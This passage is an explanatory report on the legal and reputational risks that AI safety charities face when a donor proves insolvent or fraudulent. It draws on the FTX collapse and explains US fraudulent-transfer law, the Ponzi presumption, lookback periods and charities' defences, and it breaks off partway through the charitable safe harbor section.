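# Legal and reputational risks to AI safety organizations from tainted donor money

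## What happens to a charity when its donor turns out to be insolvent or a fraud?

A gift to a charity can stay open to legal challenge for years, even after the charity has spent it on salaries. If the donor obtained the money by fraud, or gave it away while unable to pay creditors, the people who lost money may be able to recover it from the charity. Such a demand is commonly called a clawback, and the money is usually called tainted funds. A charity can face a clawback even if it did nothing wrong and knew of no wrongdoing.

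AI safety groups, which do research and policy work to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, faced this problem in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX's founder had begun funding the field on a large scale earlier that year. FTX filed for bankruptcy in Delaware, so most of the relevant law is American. This is not legal advice, and a group that receives a demand needs its own bankruptcy lawyer.

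### The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried controlled Alameda Research, which he started in 2017 to trade cryptocurrency on its own account, and FTX, an exchange that followed in 2019. Customers deposited money with FTX to buy and sell cryptocurrencies, and he promised them that it kept their deposits safe. *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (Parker 2026), the opinion of the federal appeals court in New York, describes evidence that he had moved billions of dollars of their money to Alameda and elsewhere. Special privileges in FTX's software gave Alameda a $65 billion credit line. When crypto prices fell in 2022, Alameda's lenders recalled some of their loans, and Alameda repaid lenders with FTX customers' money. On 2 November a news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet. Customers rushed to withdraw, FTX could not pay them, and on 11 November it filed for bankruptcy.

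A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. The appeals court upheld the conviction, sentence and forfeiture on 12 June 2026. According to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*, he has since taken the case to the Supreme Court. He had wanted to show the jury that his investments later did well and that customers might get everything back. The appeals judges held that this made no difference, because he had defrauded the customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda. On that reasoning, a later recovery in a donor's investments does not make the gifts he has already made any less tainted.

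The FTX Foundation was the charitable side of the business. In late February 2022 it opened the Future Fund, which made grants meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects and planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly $1 billion. In mid-2022 the fund reported that it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, and Fortune (2022) reported that it had awarded $160 million by 1 September. Of the 262, 76 were for artificial intelligence, worth about $20 million, or 15% of the money. That probably understates what reached AI safety groups, since the fund filed another $34 million under effective altruism, the movement for evidence-based giving from which many of those groups grew. Sixty of the 76 AI grants came through outside people who had been given their own budgets by the fund, and those sixty averaged less than $200,000, so many of the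 recipients were individuals or very small projects without a lawyer.

### From a customer's deposit to a payroll, and back

A customer who wired money to FTX in the spring of 2022 to buy bitcoin could have ended up funding a charitable grant. According to Parker, Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder and chief technology officer, testified that some customer deposits "went into Alameda's bank account instead". Another account that received customer deposits was named North Dimension. The FTX Foundation funded its grants from that account and several others, all of which mixed customer and company money. On 30 June 2022 it sent $400,000 directly from North Dimension, without passing it through an endowment, to a group that made animated YouTube videos about effective altruism. If the group spent a customer's dollar on an animator's wages and the animator spent it on rent, that dollar would, for practical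 purposes, have been gone by the autumn.

When FTX customers asked for their deposits back in November 2022, the company did not have the money. A company in that position can file a petition with a bankruptcy court. From the petition date, its creditors, meaning everyone it owes, must stop trying to collect and submit claims instead. Everything the company owns, including its legal claims against other people, goes into one pool called the bankruptcy estate. In a liquidation under Chapter 7 of the US Bankruptcy Code, a trustee manages the estate for the creditors. Under Chapter 11, which allows the business to keep operating, the company's own management normally does. FTX filed under Chapter 11 together with more than a hundred affiliated companies, and John J. Ray III, who had managed the energy company Enron after its collapse, replaced Bankman-Fried as chief executive.

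Ray's team put the exchange's debt to customers at about $8.7 billion, The Block reported. Ray also said that, even with forensic accountants, it was extremely hard to tell customers' deposits from FTX's operating funds, according to Finance Magnates' *FTX Bankruptcy Team Releases Second Investigative Report; $7B Recovered*. Nobody can show which dollars belonged to which customer, which is one reason customers don't make claims against the video maker themselves. The estate's managers make the claim for all the creditors, and whatever they recover goes back into the pool.

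A bankruptcy estate can undo some payments made before the petition date. Managers who expect their company to fail may repay a friendly lender first or move assets to relatives, which would leave the other creditors to bear the loss. The estate can therefore undo a preference, which is a payment of an existing debt shortly before bankruptcy, usually within 90 days, that favours one creditor over the others. It can also undo a fraudulent transfer, which is a payment that cheated or unfairly harmed the creditors. For fraudulent transfers, the Bankruptcy Code's own lookback period is two years, which in FTX's case reached back to November 2020. The Future Fund opened in February 2022, so every grant it paid fell inside that period.

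A payment can be legally "fraudulent" even if the recipient is entirely innocent, because the word describes the payer's side of the transaction. Gifts are the hardest payments to defend because the payer gets nothing back for them, whereas a landlord who took FTX's rent had at least supplied an office. A charity's research may have been worth far more to the world than the grant that paid for it, but the donor's bankruptcy estate cannot use that research to repay creditors.

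In July 2023, the FTX estate's lawyers sued Bankman-Fried and three other former executives, alleging that the FTX Foundation "served little purpose other than to enhance the public stature of Defendants" (Schwartz, 2023, *Sam Bankman-Fried's brother included on FTX Foundation memo about buying an island*). If that is right, the executives got the benefit and the companies' creditors got none of it, which weakens the argument that a company gains a better reputation by giving to charity.

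Whether or not the charity repays the money, someone blameless bears the loss. Customers can argue that they lost their own money and the charity did not. The charity can argue that it spent the grant honestly and as intended, and that repayment would come at the expense of its staff and other donors. US law gives charities some protection through a defence for recipients who gave value in good faith and a safeguard for certain gifts by individuals. Neither fits easily when, as with FTX, the grant came from a company's bank account and the charity gave nothing in return that creditors could use.

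### Four kinds of exposure

When a donor turns out to be insolvent or a fraud, the charity may have to repay the donor's bankruptcy estate, face claims from prosecutors or victims, lose money the donor pledged, and suffer damage to its reputation. These problems can occur separately. If an honest donor goes bankrupt, the charity may face estate claims and unpaid pledges even though no crime occurred. A fraudster who is still solvent may bring prosecutors and bad publicity without any bankruptcy.

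FTX's lawyers worked from a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations, starting with the largest. They concluded that pursuing the smallest gifts would probably cost more than it recovered, so small grants had some practical protection regardless of the strength of the recipient's legal case. More than 50 non-profits returned about $70 million without a lawsuit.

Criminal proceedings are separate from any bankruptcy case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years* puts the theft from customers at over $8 billion, in addition to more than $1.7 billion taken from investors and $1.3 billion from lenders. Judge Kaplan authorised the government to compensate victims from the proceeds of crime it recovers through forfeiture. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* explains that the $11 billion forfeiture order is a money judgment against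 Bankman-Fried personally. The order therefore does not by itself require anything of a grantee.

When a donor goes bankrupt, pledged payments stop before any lawsuit can start. The news organisation ProPublica expected further grant instalments in April 2023 and April 2024 from Building a Stronger Future, another of Bankman-Fried's giving vehicles. Within days of the bankruptcy, Fortune reported, ProPublica's leaders told staff that the payments were on hold and that they would find other resources for the work. A group with a binding grant agreement can file a claim as an unsecured creditor, but it then has to wait with the other creditors. The estate may also seek money from the group while still owing it money.

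Reputational damage is the least predictable of the four. The 2023 lawsuit was against executives, but the lawyers who brought it also ridiculed particular grants, including those for the YouTube videos and a book about "humans' utility functions", and called the foundation's projects "frequently misguided and sometimes dystopian", as Schwartz reported. Newspapers printed these remarks even though they came from lawyers trying to win a case. The grant recipients were not parties to the suit and had no occasion to answer in court. Official scrutiny can also outlast the news coverage. Effective Ventures, a British charity that had taken FTX money, went through a statutory inquiry by the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales. Eighteen months after the collapse, when the inquiry had ended, Effective Ventures (2024) reported that the Commission had found no wrongdoing and had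 credited the trustees with acting "diligently and quickly".

### Why AI safety groups are more exposed than most charities

A hospital charity with thousands of small givers can lose any one of them and hardly notice. AI safety groups mostly live on a few large funders, and the funders in turn draw on few fortunes. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that the funding platform Manifund last updated on 1 November 2026, gives these estimates for the largest of them:

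| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409M | $1B | Mainly Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Not given |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100M | More than a dozen pooled donors |
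| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |

Manifund calls many of these numbers best guesses. Some money is counted twice because one funder gives to another, and Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 covers other catastrophic risks as well as AI. Even so, funding is clearly concentrated. Coefficient supplied about 72% of the combined total from the digest's thirteen funders in 2025 and is on course for about 54% in 2026.

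The fall from 72% to 54% overstates how independent the field has become, because the same people finance several of the funders. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, Moskovitz funded $29 million of the recommended $63 million and Tallinn funded the remaining $34 million. Both also put money into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new service through which several funders share evaluators. A group with grants from Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons might list three funders on its website while getting most of that money from Moskovitz and Tallinn.

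Individual groups show the same pattern to different degrees. Epoch AI's *Funders*, which lists the research institute's larger donations, records $22.7 million in general support from Coefficient in October 2026, after $8.5 million in April 2025. The research group FAR.AI has a wider funding base. It announced over $30 million in commitments for 2025 from principal supporters including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and a fund backed by the AI industry, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

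Concentrated funding increases the damage when a donor fails, though it does not make fraud more likely, and there is no suggestion that Moskovitz's or Tallinn's money is tainted. Suppose a group spends $2 million a year, half of it from one donor, and has already spent that half when the donor fails. Meeting a demand for the $1 million would take everything its other donors give in a year, just as the group has to replace the lost half of its budget. Other AI safety groups would probably be in the same trouble and applying to the same few remaining funders.

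The likelihood of trouble depends on where a donor's fortune comes from. Crypto wealth can vanish within weeks, as Alameda's did, and a dishonest owner of an exchange can steal its customers' money. It is hard to say how much of the field's current funding comes from crypto, because Manifund sorts funders by organisation, not by the source of their wealth. One clear case is the Navigation Fund, the foundation of Jed McCaleb, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency. It once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund judges that the money seems never to have materialised. No fraud or bankruptcy was involved, but a group might have hired staff in the expectation of receiving some of that money.

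Shares in AI companies are a newer source of donations. The OpenAI Foundation's funding is expected to go from nothing in 2025 to $250 million in 2026, and grantmakers anticipate billions of dollars more from employees of AI companies. To stay independent, Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their staff, and Coefficient by default gives the equity it acquires in AI and biosecurity firms to a malaria charity. A group that does accept such gifts is more likely to be hurt by a fall in share prices than by a clawback. Donors whose wealth is mostly one company's stock may be unable to pay their pledges if its price drops, and if the whole industry's shares fell together, several donors would default at once.

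## When can a bankruptcy estate demand a gift back?

A group that survives a donor's broken pledge may still have to repay what the donor already gave. To get a gift back, the people running the bankruptcy estate must persuade a court to undo it on a ground that federal or state law allows, then collect the money from someone who received it. The Bankruptcy Code gives these powers to "the trustee", but the managers of a Chapter 11 company normally have them too, so John Ray's team could use them for FTX.

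Suppose a software company gives an AI safety group $400,000 on 1 March 2024 and files for bankruptcy on 1 February 2027. By then the group has long since spent the money on two researchers. The company may not have been in trouble when it made the gift, and if it was, nobody at the group knew.

### Actual fraud

Section 548 of the Bankruptcy Code (Title 11 of the U.S. Code) lets the estate undo transfers made in the two years before the petition date on two grounds. The first is actual fraud, under subsection (a)(1)(A). The estate must prove that the donor made the payment with "actual intent to hinder, delay, or defraud" a creditor. Intent to delay is enough, and the creditor need not have existed at the time. If a company gives its cash away in March so that a lender it approaches in June will find nothing to seize, it has committed actual fraud against that lender. The charity's knowledge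 is irrelevant at this stage, though it matters later to the good-faith defence.

Donors seldom write down an intent to defraud creditors, so courts infer it from circumstances called badges of fraud. Minnesota's list, which the state's Supreme Court discussed in *Finn v. Alliance Bank* (2015), includes payments to insiders and payments that the debtor concealed. A grant to unrelated researchers that the donor announced on its website has neither feature.

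The estate also has to connect the fraud to the gift. Someone can raise money by lying and then give part of it away out of vanity or sincere belief in a cause, without thinking about his creditors. Bankman-Fried's conviction shows that he defrauded customers, lenders and investors, but it does not establish what he intended with each grant. It would still give an estate most of the proof it needs, because someone who knowingly gives away his depositors' money also knows that they won't be able to withdraw it.

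### Constructive fraud

The estate need not prove any bad intent under subsection (a)(1)(B). It has to show that the company got less than reasonably equivalent value for the payment, and that at least one of these was also true:

- The company was insolvent on the day, or the payment made it insolvent. A company is insolvent in this sense when its debts exceed the fair value of everything it owns. One with $10 million in assets and $9.8 million in debts is solvent until it gives away $400,000.
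- The payment left it with unreasonably small capital for its business. A company can own a valuable building and still be unable to pay next month's wages.
- It intended to take on debts that it could not pay when they fell due, or believed that it would. Minnesota's version also covers a company that reasonably should have believed this.
- It paid an insider under an employment contract, outside the ordinary course of business. Congress added this test in 2005, and a grant to an outside charity would not normally meet it.

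A gift is the easiest kind of payment to attack on this ground because the donor gets nothing back. The Code defines value as property, or the satisfaction or securing of a debt. Some courts look at how far the exchange preserved the payer's net worth, the bankruptcy lawyer Michael L. Cook wrote in *The Bankruptcy Strategist* in June 2012. The charity may have supplied the proof itself, because the tax receipt it sends an American donor normally confirms that the donor got no goods or services in return. The safeguard for individuals' gifts does not cover gifts from companies.

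A charity can also seriously contest the remaining issue, the donor's finances on the day of the gift. The estate's accountants have to reconstruct a past balance sheet for the particular company that paid, often from bad records. Bankman-Fried's argument that his investments were sound would be relevant here, though the appeals judges thought it irrelevant to his guilt. If the FTX company that paid a grant owned more than it owed that day, the estate would fail the insolvency test for that grant. It would then turn to the tests for capital and unpayable debts, where its case looks stronger. A business that owes its customers billions on demand, and has lent or spent their deposits, has little capital to run on, however valuable its venture investments may become.

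### Borrowing state law

Under section 544(b) of the Bankruptcy Code, *Trustee as lien creditor and as successor to certain creditors and purchasers* (2024), the estate can also undo a transfer that an unsecured creditor could have undone under state law. Trustees rely on this power in many cases, usually because it lets them reach older transfers, according to *Fraudulent Transfers*, a chapter of a bankruptcy treatise.

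Most states (43 by Cook's 2012 count) have adopted some version of a model statute, the Uniform Fraudulent Transfer Act. In 2014 the commission that drafts such models revised it and renamed it the Uniform Voidable Transactions Act, partly because "fraudulent" misled people about claims that involve no fraud. The elements are close to those of section 548, and courts use federal decisions to interpret the state acts. The usual lookback is four years, twice the federal one. For actual fraud, the Texas version that the Fifth Circuit applied in *Janvey v. Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee, Inc.* (2013) allows four years from the transfer or, if later, one year from when the claimant discovered the transfer or reasonably could have. Minnesota allows six years for actual fraud, starting only when the injured party discovers the facts.

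The estate must identify a real creditor who held such a claim on the petition date, but one creditor with a small claim is enough. Outside bankruptcy, a creditor who is owed $500 can recover no more than $500 by undoing a $400,000 gift. Since the Supreme Court decided *Moore v. Bay* in 1931, courts have let a bankruptcy estate that uses that creditor's rights undo the whole gift and share the proceeds among the creditors.

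### Collecting the money

Once a court has undone the gift, section 550 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code, *Liability of Transferee of Avoided Transfer* (2023), allows the estate to recover the property itself or, if the court so orders, its value. A charity that has already spent the money would therefore still owe the same sum from its current funds.

The estate can seek the money from the first recipient, anyone for whose benefit the donor made the payment, or a later recipient. If the AI safety group had regranted $100,000 of its $400,000 to a student project, the estate could demand the full $400,000 from the group, or try to get $100,000 of it from the students, who would have extra defences as later recipients. It cannot collect the same money twice. The estate must sue to recover the money within a year of the ruling against the gift, or before the bankruptcy case closes if that comes sooner,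 though estates generally ask for the ruling and the money in a single lawsuit.

### Preferences, pledges and the 90-day window

For most FTX grantees, fraudulent-transfer claims deserved more attention than preference claims, but advice in the days after the collapse emphasized preferences. It described them as the most common kind of clawback and warned that anyone who had received money within the 90-day window, which began about 11 August 2022, would probably get a demand. It said fraudulent-transfer claims were less common and tended to concern large or irregular payments.

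Section 547 of the Bankruptcy Code lets an estate recover preferences, which are certain payments a company made on existing debts in the 90 days before its bankruptcy petition, or within a year if the creditor was an insider. The company must have been insolvent when it paid, and the payment must have given the creditor more than it would have received in a Chapter 7 liquidation. Courts presume insolvency during the 90 days, which makes these claims fairly cheap to bring against suppliers and lenders. But an outright gift pays no existing debt, and the charity that receives it is not a creditor, so it normally makes no difference whether a grant arrived 20 or 200 days before the petition.

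The video makers' grant arrived 134 days before FTX's petition, so the 90-day rule did not reach it, but it could still be challenged under section 548. Section 548 has no minimum amount, so small grantees would have been wrong to rely on the exemption for small preferences, which covered totals under $7,575 in a business bankruptcy of that date.

If a donor has made a binding pledge, the charity is a creditor and each instalment pays an existing debt. In Finn, the Minnesota judges held that any legally enforceable right to payment counts as an existing debt under their state's act, though states differ on when a charitable promise becomes enforceable. The estate may be able to recover, as a preference, an instalment paid in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing. The charity's most likely defense is the exception for debts that both sides incurred and settled in the ordinary course of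 their affairs. Payments made on schedule for two years would fit that exception better than a year's money suddenly paid early.

An older instalment of a binding pledge is safer for a charity than an outright gift made on the same date, but only if the donor was in good financial health when it signed the pledge or signed it before the lookback period. Suppose that a healthy company signs a binding four-year pledge and goes bankrupt in the third year. An instalment it paid six months before the petition is too old to be a preference, and the company received value for it because the payment settled a debt. The estate would do best to challenge the pledge itself. Section 548 covers obligations as well as payments, and a company gets no more value for promising $400,000 to a charity than for giving it. If the company had been insolvent when it signed, and had signed within the lookback period,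 the court could undo the pledge, and the later payments would no longer settle any debt.

### The Ponzi presumption

Proving a donor's intent or finances gift by gift is slow and expensive. In many federal courts, an estate can skip much of this work if it shows that the donor ran a Ponzi scheme, a fraud in which the operator pays earlier investors with later investors' money and pretends the payments are profits. These courts reason that the operator must know the scheme will collapse and leave the last investors unpaid. They therefore presume that he makes payments from it with intent to defraud, and they treat the scheme as insolvent from its first day.

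The presumption that the donor intended to defraud creditors nearly decides the case against a charity. A charity that took the money in good faith must also prove that it gave equivalent value, and it cannot do so for a gift.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, applied the presumption to political donations in the 2013 Janvey case. R. Allen Stanford sold more than $7 billion of bank certificates of deposit by promising very high returns, and from at least 1999 he paid earlier buyers largely with later buyers' money. Between 2000 and 2008, he, his finance chief James Davis and their companies made 49 contributions, worth about $1.6 million, to five Democratic and Republican party committees. After the scheme collapsed in 2009, a court acting at the request of the Securities and Exchange Commission appointed Ralph Janvey as receiver, an official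 who takes control of a business's assets. Janvey sued the committees under the Texas act in February 2010.

Janvey had a forensic accountant's reconstruction of the business and Davis's guilty plea. The committees had no evidence that the scheme did not exist, and they did not try to show that they had given anything of equivalent value in return. They had to repay the contributions, including some that were ten years old. Some contributions were in Stanford's or Davis's own name, but the judges thought this made no difference because the money had come from the companies. A founder's personal cheque to a charity may therefore be recoverable if the money came from the founder's company.

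The committees also argued that Janvey had sued too late, since they had reported the donations to a federal agency and newspapers had covered them. The judges disagreed because the one-year period for bringing a claim began when he could reasonably have discovered that the donations were fraudulent, and knowing that they existed was not enough. He had sued less than six months after Davis pleaded guilty. By the same reasoning, the one-year period for a future receiver does not begin just because a charity lists its donors on its website.

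A year earlier, in *American Cancer Society v. Cook* (2012), the Fifth Circuit had let a charity keep its money. Giant, a group of Texas companies, had raised about $13.4 million by selling shares in oil and gas drilling programmes. The Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that much of this went on the owner's personal expenses. Giant had also given the American Cancer Society at least $240,000 over three years to sponsor its Cattle Baron's Ball. The receiver, Karen Cook, swore that Giant was a "Ponzi-type scheme", and the trial court had ordered the charity to repay everything.

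The appeals judges reversed the order. Karen Cook's lawyer could not point to any exhibit showing a payment from Giant to an investor, and without such payments there is no Ponzi scheme. "Not all securities frauds are Ponzi schemes," the court wrote. Cook also argued that Giant had made the donations to lure new investors, but offered no supporting facts. The judges also rejected fairness as a ground for repayment, partly because the charity had spent heavily on the ball in reliance on Giant's sponsorship.

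The American Cancer Society won because the receiver's evidence was weak, so the case offers charities only limited reassurance. The judges never reached the charity's defences of good faith and value. The commentator Michael Cook thought the receiver would have won with the Ponzi presumption, and found it inexplicable that she had not pleaded constructive fraud. For that claim, she would have had to show only that Giant was insolvent and received nothing of equivalent value for its money. A better-prepared receiver might have recovered the $240,000 without alleging a Ponzi scheme.

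The most thorough criticism of the presumption comes from Finn, in which the Minnesota Supreme Court rejected it entirely. A lending company, First United Funding, had sold banks shares in loans. From 2002, some of the loans were fictitious, and in other cases the company sold shares worth more than the loans themselves. The receiver sought the profits of banks that had bought shares in real loans, and a trial court had ordered one of them, Alliance Bank, to pay $1,235,388. The Supreme Court sided with the bank.

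The court relied largely on the text of the state's act, which deals with individual transfers and never mentions Ponzi schemes. Legislators had listed badges of fraud for courts to weigh but made none of them conclusive, so judges had no authority to add one that was. A court could still infer fraudulent intent from the existence of a scheme, but the charity or bank could dispute that inference. The judges also doubted that a Ponzi scheme is always insolvent from the start. Ponzi's own was, because he never had a real business, but a company can begin honestly and turn to fraud later, or have honest operations that keep it solvent for years. A gift the company made while it was still honest is an ordinary gift.

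Finn binds courts only on Minnesota law. A bankruptcy judge in the case of Tom Petters, another Minnesota fraudster, had read Finn narrowly. But in 2018 the federal appeals court for the region followed Finn and upheld the dismissal of a $250 million suit against two banks (Schulte Roth & Zabel, *Eighth Circuit Rejects Ponzi Scheme Presumption*, 2018).

Other courts have kept the presumption but narrowed it. Paul Bonapfel, a bankruptcy judge in Atlanta, had to decide whether a stockbroker must return about $6 million that a Ponzi operator had paid in ordinary brokerage transactions. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, he complained that five federal appeals courts had adopted the presumption without noticing that tricking people into investing is different from hiding assets from creditors. Taken literally, the presumption would let an estate sue the fraudster's landlord and cleaners.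 He confined it to payments that directly and materially help to draw in future investors, and ruled for the broker. Under his test, the presumption would probably still apply to payments for television advertisements aimed at investors. It is less clear whether it would apply to a charitable donation. An estate could argue that philanthropy made the fraudster look trustworthy, but it would need evidence, which Karen Cook lacked, that this brought in investors.

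FTX fits the Ponzi presumption poorly. It ran a working exchange, and most customers were there to hold and trade cryptocurrency, with no promise of a fixed return. Alameda's use of customers' deposits to repay its lenders comes closer to a Ponzi scheme, since one group's money paid debts to another and hid the shortfall. That might be enough for some courts, which define Ponzi schemes by what one bankruptcy judge called "a general pattern, rather than specific requirements". But the Fifth Circuit's definition requires false profits for earlier investors, and the lenders were getting their loans back. The Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, where FTX filed, is not among Bonapfel's five circuits. The FTX estate had little need of the presumption anyway, because it could rely on constructive fraud and on the evidence of Bankman-Fried's intent from his criminal trial.

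### How long a gift stays exposed

The lookback period determines which gifts an estate can try to recover, but the estate also has a separate deadline to sue. Section 546(a) of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code gives it two years from the order for relief, the formal start of the case. When a company files its own petition, as FTX did in November 2022, the order for relief takes effect on the petition date. As long as the state-law period is still running on that date, the estate gets the full two years to sue, even if the state period would have ended a week later.

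For the software company's gift of 1 March 2024, the result depends heavily on when the company files:

| Petition date | Two-year federal lookback | Four-year state lookback | Usual last day to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2026 | Inside | Inside | 1 February 2028 |
| 1 February 2027 | Outside | Inside | 1 February 2029 |
| 28 February 2028 | Outside | Inside | 28 February 2030 |
| 3 April 2028 | Outside | Outside | None, unless a longer period applies |

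On the dates in the original example, the company files two years and eleven months after the gift. That is too late for the estate to use section 548, but it can rely on the four-year state period and sue until 1 February 2029, almost five years after the gift. If the company had filed at the end of February 2028 instead, the estate could have sued until almost six years after the gift. By then the group might have new directors, and the staff who dealt with the donor could have left. Missing records hurt both sides, but a charity that wants to prove its good faith needs its old emails and grant agreements.

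The estate can sometimes sue over gifts more than six years old. If the court appoints a first trustee before the two years are up, the estate has at least a year from the appointment, which can bring the total close to seven years in an extreme case. A charity can also extend the deadline by signing a tolling agreement, usually to gain time for settlement talks. If the estate can prove actual fraud, a discovery rule like the one in Texas may let it sue over much older gifts, as the party committees found. The estate loses the right to sue if the bankruptcy case closes before the deadline.

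The longest periods come from government creditors. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) generally has ten years to collect a tax after assessing it, and ordinary state time limits do not bind it. Bankrupt companies often owe tax, and several bankruptcy courts have let trustees use the IRS's longer period under section 544(b) to reach transfers that the four-year limit would have protected. At least one court has refused, reasoning that the longer period exists to protect public revenue, not private creditors. Where courts allow it, a company that owed federal tax when it filed for bankruptcy in February 2027 could expose its grantees to claims over gifts from as far back as 2017.

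## What defences does a charity have, and how have they fared in court?

A charity that cannot disprove the donor's intent or insolvency may still have a defence that entitles it to keep the money. Legislators wrote most of these defences for people who had traded with the bankrupt company or for churches that had collected tithes, and few of them fit a company's grant to a research group. Charities that have won in court mostly did so because the other side lacked evidence or legal standing, or because a state legislature had just changed the law in the charities' favour.

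### Value: Scholes and the Golf Channel

Section 548(c) of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code allows a recipient that took a payment "for value and in good faith" to keep it, up to the value it gave the debtor in exchange. The recipient has to prove both value and good faith. The defence works even if the debtor meant to defraud its creditors, so it protects an electrician who rewired a fraudster's office. If a company paid an AI safety group $400,000 for a security review worth $150,000, the group could keep $150,000.

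The leading case on gifts is *Scholes v. Lehmann* (1995), decided by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Michael Douglas, a Chicago commodities trader, raised $30 million between 1987 and 1989 by promising investors 10 to 20 percent a month, and paid those returns mostly out of investors' own money. He also gave more than $2 million to 16 charities, according to Christianity Today's *Tainted Funds Must Be Returned*. When the receiver, Steven Scholes, sued to recover the gifts, nine charities settled, and a trial judge ordered the other seven to repay more than $500,000, which they had already spent. Christianity Today's *Suit Seeks Return of Tainted Donations* (1991) reported that Proclamation International, a missionary group, had sent its $51,000 to Uganda, and that many of the charities expected that losing would ruin them.

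Five religious charities took the case to the Seventh Circuit and lost. Judge Richard Posner, who wrote the opinion, readily concluded that a gift to a charity brings the donor nothing of equal worth: "Otherwise it would not be a gift, but an exchange." The charities pointed out that courts often enforce charitable pledges as contracts, which require each side to give something. Posner answered that a promise to give may be a contract, but the gift itself is not a promise. A contract can also be valid when the two sides give unequal amounts, whereas creditors are unharmed only if the company got back about as much as it paid out.

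Posner found it harder to decide whether innocent charities should pay back money they had already spent, some of it on earthquake relief in San Francisco and a children's dormitory in Africa. The Illinois statute made no exception for charities, and he thought only legislators could add one. He conceded that a court free to weigh fairness might side with the charities, since the investors had been foolish to believe in the returns they were promised. The charities also argued that a court could order them to hand back only the donated money itself, which no longer existed. Posner rejected this argument because anyone who received a doubtful payment would then hurry to spend it.

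After Scholes, a charity that wants to prove value must show that the donor's company received something. It might argue that its good name helped the donor's business, as advertising would. The Golf Channel, a sports broadcaster, actually sold advertising to Allen Stanford's fraudulent bank, and its dispute with the receiver, Ralph Janvey, shows how far that argument can go.

The Fifth Circuit first ordered the Golf Channel to return everything it had earned from advertising a Ponzi scheme. The judges reasoned that advertising had "no value" to the scheme's creditors, though the same service might be "quite valuable" to the creditors of an honest business, according to Justia's *Janvey v. Golf Channel, Inc*. When the channel asked for a rehearing, the judges withdrew that opinion and asked the Texas Supreme Court what state law required. That court sided with the channel in *Janvey v. The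 Golf Channel* (2016). A court should judge value objectively, at the time of the exchange, and not by the payment's later effect on the debtor's finances, according to the passage quoted in 600 Camp's *Golf Channel gets out of the rough*. McDermott's *Texas Supreme Court Resolves Fraudulent Transfer Value Defense for Fifth Circuit* explains that a recipient can prove value by showing that it fully performed a lawful, arm's-length contract at market price, supplied something with objective value, and did so in the ordinary course of its business. The Fifth Circuit then ruled for the channel.

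The two courts disagreed about whether to judge value from the creditors' point of view or the broadcaster's. Advertisements that draw more victims into a fraud harm its creditors, but a broadcaster who knows nothing of the fraud charges the same for an hour of airtime whoever buys it. Posner had already taken the creditors' view in Scholes, where an investor who had profited argued that by reinvesting he had kept Douglas's companies going longer. Posner replied that a longer-running fraud only increases the losses. The same reasoning would defeat a charity that claimed to have given value by improving a fraudster's reputation.

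Even the Texas test helps a charity only if it sold something. A conference that charges every sponsor $20,000 for a stand and ten tickets could probably keep a fraudster's $20,000. A group that received a $400,000 grant and only thanked the donor on its website could not, because the thanks are not worth $400,000 on the market. The test may not apply outside Texas. The American Bankruptcy Institute reported that the Fifth Circuit called the Texas statute "unique" because it defines value by the market. The same judges had earlier decided the other way under section 548, so an estate suing over a recent payment in Texas could rely on that section to avoid the state's test.

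### Competing tests of good faith

The Bankruptcy Code does not define good faith. Under the lenient test, a recipient loses the defence only if it knew of the fraud or deliberately avoided finding out. Under the stricter test, which is more common, it also loses the defence if it ignored facts that would have made a reasonable person ask questions. Posner used similar wording in Scholes, where Douglas's former wife would lose everything she had received if the payments proved to be actual fraud and she "knew or should have known" of his intent. Judges who apply the stricter test disagree about recipients that ignored a warning sign. Some allow the defence if a proper inquiry would have found nothing, while others deny it because the recipient should have asked anyway.

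Suppose the director of an AI safety group reads a news story in September claiming that a donor's exchange lends out its customers' deposits, dismisses it as gossip, and accepts a grant from the donor in October. Under the lenient test, she probably still acted in good faith. Under the stricter one, she would need to show that she asked the donor about the story, and perhaps that she did not settle for a vague reassurance.

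The choice of test for good faith has seldom decided a charity's case. A charity that gave nothing in return for a donation can lose even if it checked its donors carefully. Doug Kelley, the receiver and bankruptcy trustee for Tom Petters's collapsed businesses in Minnesota, said in the Star Tribune's *College of St. Benedict gets reprieve on return of $2 million* that "every one of these charities took the money in good faith", but he demanded it back. Good faith helps a charity more if it sold a service, and it may help in settlement talks.

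### The charitable safe harbor

In the 1990s, trustees in the bankruptcies of ordinary families began suing churches over tithes, regular gifts that are often a tenth of a believer's income. They argued that an insolvent family received nothing of equivalent value for its tithe. Arrowsmith and Falabella's *A Trustee's Dilemma* cites the 1992 Minnesota case against the Crystal Evangelical Free Church as an example. Churches could invoke the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, which limits government burdens on religious practice. But in 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the act as it applied to the states, and members of Congress feared that churches would also lose its protection in bankruptcy. The law professor Douglas Laycock told them that 97 percent of consumer bankruptcies had no assets to distribute, so churches would become the main source of money for creditors.

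Congress responded in 1998 with the Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act, which created the charitable safe harbor in section 548(a)(2). It protects secular charities as well as churches. A gift qualifies if it meets these conditions:

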